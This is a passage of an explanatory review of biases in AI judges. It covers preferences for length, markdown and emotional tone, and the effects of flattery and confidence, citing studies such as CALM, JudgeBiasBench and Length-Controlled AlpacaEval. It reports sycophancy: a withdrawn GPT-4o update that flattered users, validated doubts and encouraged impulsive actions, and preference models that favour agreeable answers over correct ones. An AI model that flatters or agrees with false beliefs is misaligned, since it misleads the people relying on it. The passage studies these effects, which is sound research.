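The effect of length is harder to isolate than that of layout because a longer answer usually contains more information. Soumik used two sets of pairs to distinguish a preference for length from an ability to recognise a complete answer.

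In the first set, Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded 50 short answers without adding facts. The short versions averaged 64 words and the long ones 178. The padding score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter. In the second set, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, so the longer version was better.

A judge that always picked the longer answer would score +1 on the padded pairs and get every truncated pair right. A judge that favored complete answers and ignored padding would score about zero on the padded pairs and also get every truncated pair right. A judge that couldn't tell the answers apart would score zero on the padded pairs and 50% on the truncated pairs. The padded pairs therefore measure bias toward length, and the truncated pairs show whether a low score on the padded pairs comes from ignoring padding or from failing to tell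 the answers apart.

| Judge | Padding score | Chose the complete answer over the truncated one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured padding, while GPT-4o and Claude did not, even though both could recognise a complete answer. One passage of the paper describes all five judges as preferring concise answers, but the paper's table contradicts this. Claude's negative score is weak evidence that it prefers shorter answers, because with 50 pairs, chance alone can move a score near zero by almost 0.28 in either direction.

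The design has two other weaknesses. Soumik did not repeat these pairs in the opposite order, and the longer answer was in the first slot in 34 of the 50. A judge that always chose the first slot would score +0.36 even if length did not affect its choices. It would also get every truncated pair right, because the complete answer always came first. The second weakness is that in 16 pairs the supposed expansion was shorter than the original, so the longer answer was in the second slot. Soumik kept those pairs and counted whichever answer was longer, so a judge that chose the longer answer was not always choosing the padded one.

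### Why studies of length bias disagree

Norman and colleagues' results for 21 judges are much more reassuring. On MT-Bench, they correlated the difference in length between two answers with the judge's verdict, and every correlation was below 0.011. They suggest that length bias is now a minor practical concern in standard pairwise judging, but caution that they used only one prompt and one way of measuring the bias.

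Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) compared judges with people in *PRIMEAPE* and found a clear bias towards longer answers. Their benchmark has 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, each with human verdicts on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Averaged over languages and criteria, twelve judges favoured the longer answer 64.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for humans. Ten of the twelve favoured it more often than humans did.

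Three of the same models appear in all three experiments:

| Judge | Padding score (Soumik) | Length correlation (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for longer answers beyond that of humans (Mikhailov and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.001 | +9.9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.003 | +2.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.004 | +6.6 points |

Which judge is more biased depends on the experiment. In Soumik's experiment, where the long answers were mostly filler, padding swayed Claude less than Gemini. In PRIMEAPE, where the answers came from different models and differed in content as well as length, Claude exceeded the human preference for length by more than Gemini did. Both results can be true, because a judge can recognise obvious filler and still overrate a long answer that has some substance.

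The near-zero correlations are harder to reconcile with the other results. A correlation near zero does not by itself show that a judge is unbiased. If the better answers in a dataset tend to be longer, a perfect judge's preferences would correlate positively with length, and a judge whose preferences showed no correlation would be undervaluing long answers.

The correlations are also surprisingly small. All 21 are within 0.02 of zero, which is about how far chance alone would typically move a correlation with 2,391 comparisons. The way the two orders were combined could explain this. A judge that prefers the longer answer in both orders votes for the first slot in one order and the second slot in the other. If the calculation reverses the verdict but not the length difference, the two votes cancel and the correlation disappears. It is unclear whether this happened, but the result is too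 unusual to justify ignoring length.

Zarei and colleagues found a much stronger link between length and verdict in their study of news summaries, with a correlation of about 0.25. Before they controlled for length, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, and winners were on average 13 or 14 words longer than losers. One of their judges, GPT-4o-mini, also had the largest excess over humans in PRIMEAPE, at 11.3 points, but a correlation of only 0.010 in Norman and colleagues' test. Judges also differed in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, where three of the four had a length bias and the fourth, Skywork, did not.

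PRIMEAPE's evidence is the most useful for deciding what counts as bias because it includes human labels, but ties complicate the comparison. Humans called a tie far more often than the judges did, and each tie pulls the share for the longer answer towards 50%. For example, if humans and a judge both choose the longer answer 70% of the time when they pick a winner, but humans call a tie in 40% of cases and the judge in 10%, their shares are 62% and 68%. The judge appears to have a six-point bias even though both favour longer answers equally when they pick a winner.

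This problem affects overall quality least, because humans called a tie on only 13.8% of those comparisons. There the judges exceeded humans by 3.2 points on average. The excess was concentrated where the lengths differed most. It was −0.2 points when the difference was under 25% and +9.1 points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. Mikhailov and colleagues note that content varies with length, so they can't attribute the 9.1 points to length alone. Each comparison also had only one human label, which a second person reviewed.

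The size of the bias also varied by language. Averaged over the criteria, judges favored the longer answer 7.5 points more than humans did in English but 2.8 points less in Hindi, where the annotators chose the longer answer unusually often. GPT-5 favored it 4.4 points less than humans did in English and 12.4 points more in Spanish. The English and Spanish sets differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the answers, so language may not be the cause. Whatever the cause, a correction calibrated on one set of answers could make the verdicts worse on another.

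### Asking the judge to reason first

A developer can ask the judge to analyse both answers step by step before it gives a verdict. In Soumik's experiment, this reduced the style score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude, but both judges still strongly preferred markdown.

The same instruction made some judges more favourable to padding. GPT-4o's padding score rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06. Gemini 2.5 Pro's did not change, and no judge's score fell. Soumik suggests that a more elaborate prompt may lead the judge to see the longer answer as more thorough. A judge that lists each answer's merits will also find more to list in the longer one, though the experiment did not test that explanation.

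Adding scores on five criteria did not solve the problem. With reasoning, criteria scores and answer swapping combined, Claude's style score was 0.73, slightly higher than with the plain prompt, and GPT-4o's padding score was +0.28. The same combination gave Claude its best agreement with humans on MT-Bench. A prompt can therefore improve a judge's overall accuracy while increasing its style bias.

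### Making the answers look alike

Soumik recommends removing differences in formatting before judging, or telling the judge to ignore them, but tested neither. A simple program can delete the symbols for headings, bold text and bullets from both answers. If the answers differ only in those symbols, they become identical, so the judge cannot prefer one for its formatting.

Real answers usually differ in more than markup. A bulleted list without its bullets is still a series of short fragments, and it may now read worse than an answer written as prose. Stripping the markup can also damage tables and code. If a model rewrote both answers in one format, they would read more smoothly, but the rewrite could add or lose facts. If users will see the formatted version, removing the layout removes something they may value. Stripping markup is better suited to comparing factual content than to deciding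 which chatbot people would rather use.

Length needs a different treatment, because shortening an answer means deciding what to leave out. Zarei and colleagues had the models do this themselves, asking for summaries about a tenth as long as the article. A program counted the words and returned any summary that missed the target by more than 10%, along with its word count and the size of the error, until the model got it right. Asking for a length was not enough by itself, as only 7% of GLM-4.5-Air's first drafts and 60% of GPT-OSS-120b's were within 10% of the target.

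With lengths matched, the longer summary won 57% of the decided comparisons, down from 74%. Winners were only about one word longer than losers on average, but individual pairs could differ by more because each summary only had to come within 10% of its target length. The remaining advantage may partly reflect those differences and partly something associated with length, such as which model wrote the summary. A fixed word count works well for summaries, but deciding how much to say is part of answering an open question well.

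### Holding length fixed by regression

Researchers can estimate how much length affects the verdicts and subtract that effect without changing the answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, did this for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed baseline model. They had originally left length uncontrolled because people's preference for long answers was similar to the judge's, but model developers then began to exploit the judge's preference to climb the leaderboard.

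Their regression predicts the probability that the model beats the baseline on a given prompt:

P(win) = σ(θ + φ · tanh(d / s) + ψ · γ)

- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.
- θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline.
- d is the length of the model's answer minus that of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of this difference across prompts.
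- φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model. The function tanh levels off, so that beyond a certain point extra length makes little difference.
- γ is the difficulty of the prompt, and ψ is how differently the model and the baseline respond to difficulty.

Setting the length difference d to zero in the fitted regression removes the length term. Averaging the predicted probabilities over all the prompts then estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

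If a model with θ = −0.4 and φ = 1 gives an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is tanh(1), or 0.76. Ignoring prompt difficulty, adding this to θ gives 0.36, which corresponds to a 59% chance of winning. Without the length term, the sum is −0.4 and the chance is 40%, so the model looks worse than the baseline instead of better.

The correction made AlpacaEval much harder to manipulate. Before it, one version of GPT-4 had a win rate of 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. Afterwards, its win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

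Correcting for length left some room for manipulation. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing the requested length moved one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29%. Length correction is still in use. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) applied the length control built into Arena-Hard-v2, a newer benchmark, and its own trained model's score on hard prompts fell from 20.40 to 17.30.

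Chatbot Arena's "style control" extends the idea to formatting. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a regression on human votes:

P(left answer wins) = σ(β_left − β_right + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₃z₃ + c₄z₄)

Each β is the strength of a model. The four z terms measure how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. Each is computed from (left − right) / (left + right), so 20 extra words count for more when both answers are short. The c terms measure how much each feature affects the votes. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji and emotional tone to the features.

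Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Much of the apparent appeal of lists therefore arose because answers with lists tend to be longer. Adjusting for length and formatting moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

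Because these are human votes, style control removes part of human taste from the ranking rather than correcting a judge's departure from it. The adjusted ranking is useful for comparing the substance of the answers, but it is a poor guide to which model people would choose.

### When the correction removes real quality

A regression sees only that longer answers win more often. It cannot tell whether they win because the judge likes length or because they contain more useful material. In effect, the fitted coefficient is the sum of two parts:

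φ = taste for length + extra quality that comes with length

Setting the length difference to zero removes both the judge's bias toward length and the credit for real quality that comes with length. For example, a model might write more only when a question has several parts, and answer all of them. Its long answers would deserve to win, but the regression would count those wins as an effect of length and lower the model's score. LMSYS gives a similar example, in which a worked explanation makes the answer to a reasoning question both longer and better.

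Correcting too much for length can reward a bad model. Dubois and colleagues took GPT-4's answers and cut nearly all of them to a few characters, sparing only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. A naive regression would attribute the model's losses entirely to its short answers. Without a safeguard against this, length control raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues therefore penalise large values of the length coefficient φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model first and to length second. This lowered the manipulated score to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected 3.7%.

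Adjusting for length can change the conclusion even without manipulation. In *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* (2026), AI-written peer reviews scored 0.65 points higher than human ones, and holding length fixed reduced the gap to 0.17. The smaller gap is the better estimate if the extra length was padding, but if the longer reviews found more real problems in the papers, some of the other 0.48 points was deserved.

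*JudgmentBench* (2026) shows how hard it is to separate length from quality, even with an experiment. In its original pairs, the output designed to be better was also longer 99.3% of the time. When the researchers regenerated the outputs so that the better one was shorter, human judges' preference for the excellent outputs fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The midpoint, 57.0%, estimates how often those outputs would win if length were balanced. At that rate, they would keep about a third of their original advantage over an even split. But the shorter versions may also have lost useful analysis, so the other two thirds cannot all be attributed to length bias.

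Padded pairs avoid this problem because they keep the content the same and so measure the preference for length alone. A developer could subtract only that part and leave the rest of φ in the score. The estimate would have to come from the same judge on similar prompts, and filler that a model writes on request may not resemble the padding in ordinary chatbot responses. LMSYS made a related proposal for its human votes, to run randomised trials that vary length and markdown directly.

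## Why might a judge favour polite or effusive answers?

In the most recent tests, strong judges gave a little credit for flattery, agreement and confidence, but marked down answers with an openly emotional tone, even a cheerful one. Small or specialised judges gave much more credit for flattery, agreement and confidence. None of these tests measured the effect of politeness alone.

### Six kinds of pleasant tone

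Suppose someone writes to a chatbot, "2100 is divisible by 4, so it's a leap year, isn't it?" It isn't, because a year ending in 00 is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The chatbot could soften or decorate this correction in several ways.

| Tone | What the answer adds |
|---|---|
| Courtesy | "Thanks for asking." |
| Warmth | "Don't worry, this rule catches a lot of people out." |
| Praise | "What a brilliant question!" |
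| Enthusiasm | "I love calendar puzzles!" |
| Confidence | "There is absolutely no doubt about this." |
| Agreement | "You're right, it is." |

Agreeing with a mistaken user replaces a correct answer with a false one, so a judge that rewards this agreement is rewarding an error. The other additions, such as praise, leave the answer correct. Researchers often use "sycophancy" for both praise and agreement, so a single sycophancy score can mix a fairly harmless preference for praise with a harmful preference for agreement.

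### What happens when the tone changes

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CALM, a set of automated tests for twelve biases. For the sentiment test, GPT-4-Turbo wrote two answers to each of a set of maths and science questions. Both reached the right result, but one was deliberately less clear. One of the less clear answers, for example, gives the price of a magazine with the phrase "boom, you got the mag price". GPT-4-Turbo then rewrote each answer in cheerful, sad, angry and fearful tones, with instructions to keep its length and conclusion.

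GPT-4o kept 98% of its verdicts when the worse answer was emotional, but only 42% when the better answer was. This difference shows that GPT-4o was avoiding emotional answers, though the published average of 70% hides it. Cheerfulness hurt an answer least. GPT-4o kept 73% of its verdicts when the better answer was cheerful and 24% when it was angry. Ye and colleagues concluded that judges tend to prefer unemotional text.

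Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, reran CALM's tests in October 2026 on two judges from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o era and five current ones. They used the 150 questions for which CALM's emotional rewrites are public, and shuffled the answer order because the public data always lists the better answer first. The table shows the share of verdicts that favoured the better answer, averaged over the four tones.

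| Judge | No added emotion | Emotion in the worse answer | Emotion in the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87% | 82% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 99% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 98% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98% | 99% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 99% | 30% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 99% | 27% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 98% | 18% |

When the better answer expressed emotion, every judge except GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the worse answer most of the time. Chance explains little of this, since all seven judges repeated at least 97% of their verdicts when they saw an unchanged pair again. The 2026 judges had almost no position bias left, but they reacted to emotion about as strongly as GPT-4o did.

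Three of the four tones are unpleasant, though, and few people want an angry or frightened explanation, so only the cheerful rewrites bear on effusive answers. When the better answer was made cheerful, the median 2026 judge kept 56% of its verdicts, and the five judges ranged from 45% to 70%. When the worse answer was made cheerful, the median judge kept 98%. The judges therefore penalised cheerfulness much more than they rewarded it, at least in maths and science explanations, which is the opposite of the usual belief that judges favour effusive answers.

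It is harder to say whether this penalty is a bias, because the better answer's main advantage was its clarity, and an emotional rewrite can make an explanation less clear. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate a bias against emotional language from a response to lost clarity. They found that some rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict and others changed almost none. When one 2026 judge changed its verdict on a pair, another did so 81% of the time, compared with 10% when the first judge's verdict stayed the same. Either effect could explain this pattern, since certain rewrites may have spoiled the explanation or the judges may have penalised the same phrases. Human verdicts on these pairs could settle the question, but the rerun did not include any.

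The test also cannot show that tone outweighs correctness, because both answers in each pair are correct.

### Flattery, agreement and confidence

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* introduced JudgeBiasBench, which tests the effects of emotion, confidence and sycophancy separately. It uses pairs of answers that people had already compared. Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers in each pair, adding the tone being tested to the worse one and reducing or removing it in the better one. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the rewritten pairs, and the researchers kept only those where its verdict matched the original human preference. The figures below are the percentages of initially correct verdicts that became wrong after the rewrite.

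| Judge | Emotion | Confidence | Flattery or agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.5 | 5.9 | 8.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 11.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.7 | 11.6 | 9.2 |
| o4-mini | 8.3 | 10.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.6 | 17.7 | 26.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.3 | 35.3 | 39.7 |
| Auto-J-13B | 32.7 | 45.5 | 50.3 |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 51.4 | 68.4 | 45.4 |

Auto-J and Prometheus, two models trained specifically to judge, were the most easily swayed. Prometheus changed about two thirds of its correct verdicts when the worse answer sounded more confident.

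Emotion had little effect on the stronger judges in JudgeBiasBench, yet it was the largest bias of most 2026 judges in the CALM rerun. The two results are compatible because JudgeBiasBench puts the emotion in the worse answer, so a judge that dislikes emotion reaches the right verdict more easily and looks robust. JudgeBiasBench also puts flattery and confidence in the worse answer, so it can detect a reward for these tones but not a penalty. Lukassen and colleagues therefore recommend testing each feature where it can do harm, or in both answers.

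The low percentages, losses of 3% to 8%, may reflect ordinary inconsistency rather than bias. JudgeBiasBench has no control in which a judge sees the same unchanged pair twice. In the CALM rerun, judges changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts on repeated pairs from a varied set of user questions. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, across all twelve biases in JudgeBiasBench, 384 correct verdicts became wrong and 291 wrong ones became correct, a net loss of only two percentage points. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1,087 correct verdicts became wrong and 118 wrong ones became correct, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

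The filtering step could make the benchmark understate the bias. The researchers began with 500 pairs for each tone and kept 397 for emotion, 351 for confidence and 295 for flattery or agreement. Some of the discarded rewrites had probably changed which answer was better, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts may have differed from some of the human preferences from the start. But it may also have rejected pairs because the flattery changed its verdict, in which case the filter removed the most persuasive examples. Two annotators later checked a sample of the pairs that passed the filter, but none of those it removed. The better answer was still better in all 16 sycophancy pairs they checked, though the rewrite had failed to add flattery or agreement in 3 of them.

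### Did human raters teach judges to like it?

Developers train most chat models partly on human comparisons of answers, so a judge may have picked up the raters' tastes. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed about 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data and found that whether an answer matched the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. Both people and preference models, which learn to predict such choices and guide the training of chatbots, sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. People voting in the Arena also tended to prefer very positive answers to neutral ones.

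In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o days after releasing it because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update had done well in automated evaluations and in a trial with users, although some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off.

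The episode shows how user approval can push a chatbot's own writing towards flattery. It is weaker evidence about judging, because a model that flatters people may not prefer flattery in others' answers. The GPT-4o judge in the CALM rerun was also the original version, from before the withdrawn update.

Training may also teach preference models to favour features that their raters did not. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features: length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Preference models chose the answer with the exaggerated feature in more than 60% of pairs. On average, the features had a slightly negative correlation with human preferences (−0.12) but a positive correlation with a strong reward model's preferences (+0.36). These averages cover all five features, so they don't isolate the effect of flattery.

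JudgeBiasBench includes a comparison of two reward models, which score answers instead of writing a verdict. Both are versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and both chose the better answer in about 83% of the original pairs. When the worse answer was made to sound confident, the model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series lost 6.3% of its correct choices, while the other lost 20.7%. The researchers attribute the difference to Skywork's larger and better-filtered preference data. The models differ in other ways too, but the gap shows that two judges of similar size and accuracy can respond very differently to tone, and training data is a likely reason.

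### Do judges favour text that sounds like their own?

If a chatbot usually writes warm answers, it might prefer warm answers as a judge because they are familiar. Familiarity is also one proposed explanation for self-preference. Researchers measure it with perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ ln p(tᵢ))

Here n is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the text, and p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gives token i, given the tokens before it. If the model gives every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4.

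The closest available evidence concerns the language an answer is written in rather than its tone. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether perplexity explains why judges often favour English answers. They had M-Prometheus-14B, a multilingual judge, choose between answers in English and Chinese. Its preference correlated with the difference in perplexity at about −0.3 to −0.4, so more predictable answers did somewhat better, but perplexity accounted for only about 9% to 16% of the variation. Even at the same difference in perplexity, the judge favoured an English answer more when the alternative was in Chinese than when it was also in English.

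If tone works in a similar way, familiarity is probably a minor cause. The CALM results are compatible with familiarity having some effect, since judges penalised furious maths solutions more than cheerful ones, and furious ones are presumably rarer. But most readers would also prefer a cheerful solution to a furious one, for reasons unrelated to perplexity.

### Does a vague criterion let tone affect everything else?

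A halo effect occurs when one attractive quality improves the marks for unrelated ones. For example, a friendly answer might seem more accurate. Vague criteria make this more likely, because a judge deciding which answer is more "helpful" can count almost anything as help. Under the CALM prompt, the judge gives one verdict based on the same six criteria as the 2023 MT-Bench instruction, from helpfulness to level of detail. The prompt includes warnings about order, length and the assistants' names, but does not mention tone.

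One remedy is to ask about each criterion separately. Lukassen and colleagues tried this with eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. With a single question, an emotional tone lowered an answer's probability of being chosen by an average of 0.22 to 0.34, depending on the model. When they asked six questions and averaged the results, the reduction was 0.10 to 0.32. It fell from 0.28 to 0.10 for one model, Cloudflare's Clef, but barely changed for five of the eight.

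A halo effect could persist despite this treatment, because tone might influence each of the six answers. The published results combine the criteria, so they don't show whether an emotional answer lost marks for accuracy when its facts had not changed. The penalty for emotion does not depend on a written explanation swaying the judge's verdict, because the typed decision models never write explanations.

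### Are effusive answers just longer?

Praise and encouragement add words, so a judge's preference for long answers could look like a preference for warm ones. This may partly explain the appeal of effusive answers in ordinary chatbot comparisons. It doesn't explain the CALM results well, because GPT-4-Turbo was instructed to keep each answer's length unchanged.

Recent judges may even penalise an effusive answer for its extra words. In the rerun, padding the better answer with redundant phrases lowered the median 2026 judge's accuracy from 97% to 85% but raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 86% to 95%. "What a fantastic question!" is also padding to a reader who wants only the facts, so a judge that penalises repetition might penalise it too, however it rates the tone.

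### Does a judge rely on manner when it cannot check the content?

A judge that cannot solve a problem might favour the answer that sounds more certain. In JudgeBiasBench, the more accurate judges were usually harder to sway. In the confidence test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right on 87% of the original pairs and got 5.9% of those wrong after the answers were changed, while GPT-3.5 Turbo was right on 68% and then got 35.3% of those wrong. Chance explains part of this relationship, because a weak judge gets some pairs right by luck and will get some of those wrong after any change to the answers.

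An example from Ye and colleagues shows a judge commenting on an answer's tone while missing an error in its reasoning. The question was whether "laughter" would appear on a dictionary page with the guide words "lever" and "litter". Both answers correctly said no, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet first preferred the more formal one. When that answer was rewritten in an angry tone, Claude described it as more technically precise but possibly off-putting, and chose the other, chattier answer. The formal answer had reasoned that "laughter" comes after "litter", when it actually comes before "lever". Claude repeated this mistake in its second verdict and called the answer accurate.

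Uncertainty alone cannot explain this preference. In most of the CALM tests, the typed decision models mainly changed verdicts they had been unsure about. They changed 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. Emotional tone, however, overturned even confident verdicts. Reasoning does not reliably protect a judge either. The reasoning models in JudgeBiasBench were among the hardest to sway, but GPT-6.1 Sol had the largest fall in accuracy in the CALM rerun, where it reasoned at a low setting.

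### An experiment to separate the explanations

These causes could operate together, and existing tests vary too few things at once to say how much each contributes. A better experiment would use questions with verifiable answers, some within the judge's ability and some beyond it. Each question would have a correct and an incorrect answer, each written in a plain and a gushing version. A second plain version, padded to the length of the gushing one, would control for length. People would judge the same pairs as the model.

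| Possible cause | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Tastes learned from raters | Training the same model with fewer gushing winners reduces its preference for them |
| Familiarity | The preference disappears between answers with equal perplexity |
| Halo effect | A gushing answer gets a higher mark for accuracy than a plain one with the same facts |
| Length | The padded plain answer does as well as the gushing one |
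| Inability to check content | Gushing wrong answers win mainly on questions the judge cannot solve |

JudgeBiasBench trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B as a judge with and without examples in which the worse answer had a misleading feature, such as flattery or a confident tone. Across all twelve biases, the judge lost 10.8% of its correct verdicts when trained with these examples and 20.7% when trained without them. Training can therefore reduce these biases, but this does not prove that earlier training data caused them.

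### One correct answer in two tones

The leap-year question shows how much depends on what the developer asks the judge. Here is a plain answer:

> No. A year ending in 00 is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, and 2100 is not.

And a gushing one:

> What a fantastic question, and I love that you already know about dividing by 4! There's just one fun little twist: a year ending in 00 is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. 2100 isn't, so it won't be a leap year. Keep up the amazing work!

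Both answers give the same rule and conclusion, so if the developer asks which one states the rule correctly, the judge should call a tie. If the developer asks which would encourage a nervous ten-year-old to keep asking about maths, the gushing version is a reasonable choice. For an adult who wants a quick fact, it is probably the wrong one. If the developer asks only which answer is more "helpful", a vote for the gushing version is impossible to interpret, because the judge may have counted the encouragement as help.

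Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, suggests breaking words like "helpful" into testable properties, such as whether an answer offers practical next steps and avoids jargon. In this case, the developer could ask whether the answer reaches the right conclusion, whether it explains the rule about 400, and whether its tone suits the intended reader. Tone then gets its own mark, and the developer can decide how much it should count. Tone can still affect the other two marks, as the experiment with six separate questions showed.

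Telling the judge to ignore tone is simpler. Ye and colleagues recommend such protective instructions, but neither they nor Lukassen and colleagues tested one for tone. Instructions to ignore answer order are unreliable, so one about tone might not work either.

Judges can at least recognise the problem when asked. When Ye and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to look for bias in a set of comparisons, it identified the emotional tone in 96% of the relevant cases. But when the better answer had a sad tone, the same model kept only 27% of its verdicts. A developer could use a separate tone check to select comparisons for human review, even if the judge can't correct for tone by itself.

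### When warmth is part of the answer

If someone writes that the family dog died this morning and asks how to tell a six-year-old, a sensible list of steps without any sympathy would be a poor reply. In support or companionship dialogue, the user may want comfort as much as information, so warmth is part of the answer, and a judge would be correct to prefer the warmer reply.

This objection limits what the CALM sentiment test can show, because all the test's questions come from maths and science. A judge that gives cheerful maths answers lower scores might still give credit for kindness in a reply to a grieving parent. Lukassen and colleagues warn that their results may not apply where the judge is used to estimate how a person would perceive an answer.

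But a judge can accept warmth without accepting flattery or agreement. OpenAI said that the withdrawn GPT-4o update had also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Such replies can feel supportive. If someone says they have stopped taking their heart medication because they feel fine, a caring answer has to disagree. Under a suitable criterion for this kind of dialogue, an answer would gain marks for acknowledging the person's feelings and lose marks for endorsing a false belief or a dangerous plan.

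The human reference labels need similar care. People who work in support, or who have been in the user's situation, could judge whether a reply was kind and whether it was safe. The user's immediate rating is a weaker standard, since thumbs-up ratings helped make the withdrawn GPT-4o so agreeable.

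## What changes when the judge must look at images, audio or video?

A multimodal judge receives an image, recording or video along with the prompt and the answers. It can fail in all the ways a text judge can. It can also misperceive the input, or fail to check it, and then reward whichever answer reads better. In one 2026 test, removing the image lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash by only one to three points. Other experiments show that judges do use images, but unreliably.

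### A caption with a dog that isn't there

Suppose a photograph shows a bicycle leaning on a park bench, with a brown bag on the ground, and a judge compares two captions:

- **Caption A:** "A bicycle leans against a park bench, with a bag beside it."
- **Caption B:** "A vintage bicycle rests against a weathered park bench while a small brown dog dozes in its shade."

Caption A is better because there is no dog in the photograph. A judge that could not see the photograph would probably choose B, which is more vivid and contains nothing implausible. A judge that can see it might still choose B, either because it mistakes the bag for a dog or because it never compares the captions with the photograph. A swap test would not reveal the problem, because it only checks whether the judge's choice changes with the order of the captions.

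Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, separated these two causes. They took correct answers, changed one visual detail in each, and checked whether the judge scored the altered answer at least as high as the original. When it did, they asked the judge about the image directly. A wrong reply meant the judge had misread the image, while a correct one meant it could read the image but had followed the answer's text instead.

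The small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B made errors on 30.5% of the comparisons. In 14.0% of all comparisons it misread the image and judged wrongly, and in 16.4% it judged wrongly despite reading the image correctly. For Flex-Judge-VL-7B, a model trained to judge, the shares were 9.4% and 14.1%. A lucky guess on the direct question about the image would count as a correct reading, so the 16.4% and 14.1% may be slightly too high. Even so, reading images more accurately would not by itself eliminate these judges' errors.

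Both judges did much better when the altered answer also contained faulty reasoning, because they could then reject it from the text alone. Training Flex-Judge on altered answers of both kinds cut its error rate from 23.5% to 14.3%.

### The early benchmarks, and why they disagree about length

*MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first large benchmark for judges that process images. The researchers collected 4,414 image-instruction pairs from 14 datasets, including photographs, charts and maths problems, and had six models respond. Six of the researchers supplied the human verdicts. The judges scored single answers from 1 to 5, compared answers in pairs, and ranked batches of answers.

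| Task | Measure | GPT-4V | Gemini Pro Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Correlation with human scores | 0.490 | 0.304 |
| Pairs, ties included | Agreement with humans | 63.6% | 50.9% |
| Pairs, ties excluded | Agreement with humans | 77.3% | 61.5% |
| Ranking | Distance from the human order (0 is identical) | 0.361 | 0.432 |

Gemini's scores were poor partly because it gave nearly everything about 4 out of 5. Adding three reasoning steps before the verdict reduced invented details but made agreement worse. On ten of the datasets, with ties included, agreement fell from 68.3% to 56.3% for GPT-4V (OpenAI's version of GPT-4 with image input) and from 60.9% to 29.1% for Gemini. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early misreading of the image carried through to the verdict.

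The multimodal judges also showed the familiar biases. GPT-4V slightly favoured its own answers, while Gemini treated answers from different models more evenly. Position bias was obvious in two open models, LLaVA and CogVLM. When a ranking prompt contained the example "ABCD", LLaVA returned that order 88.2% of the time. To test for length bias, the researchers had GPT-4 lengthen answers without changing their meaning. The scores GPT-4V gave rose by an average of 0.6 points and Gemini's by 0.75, which are large increases on a five-point scale.

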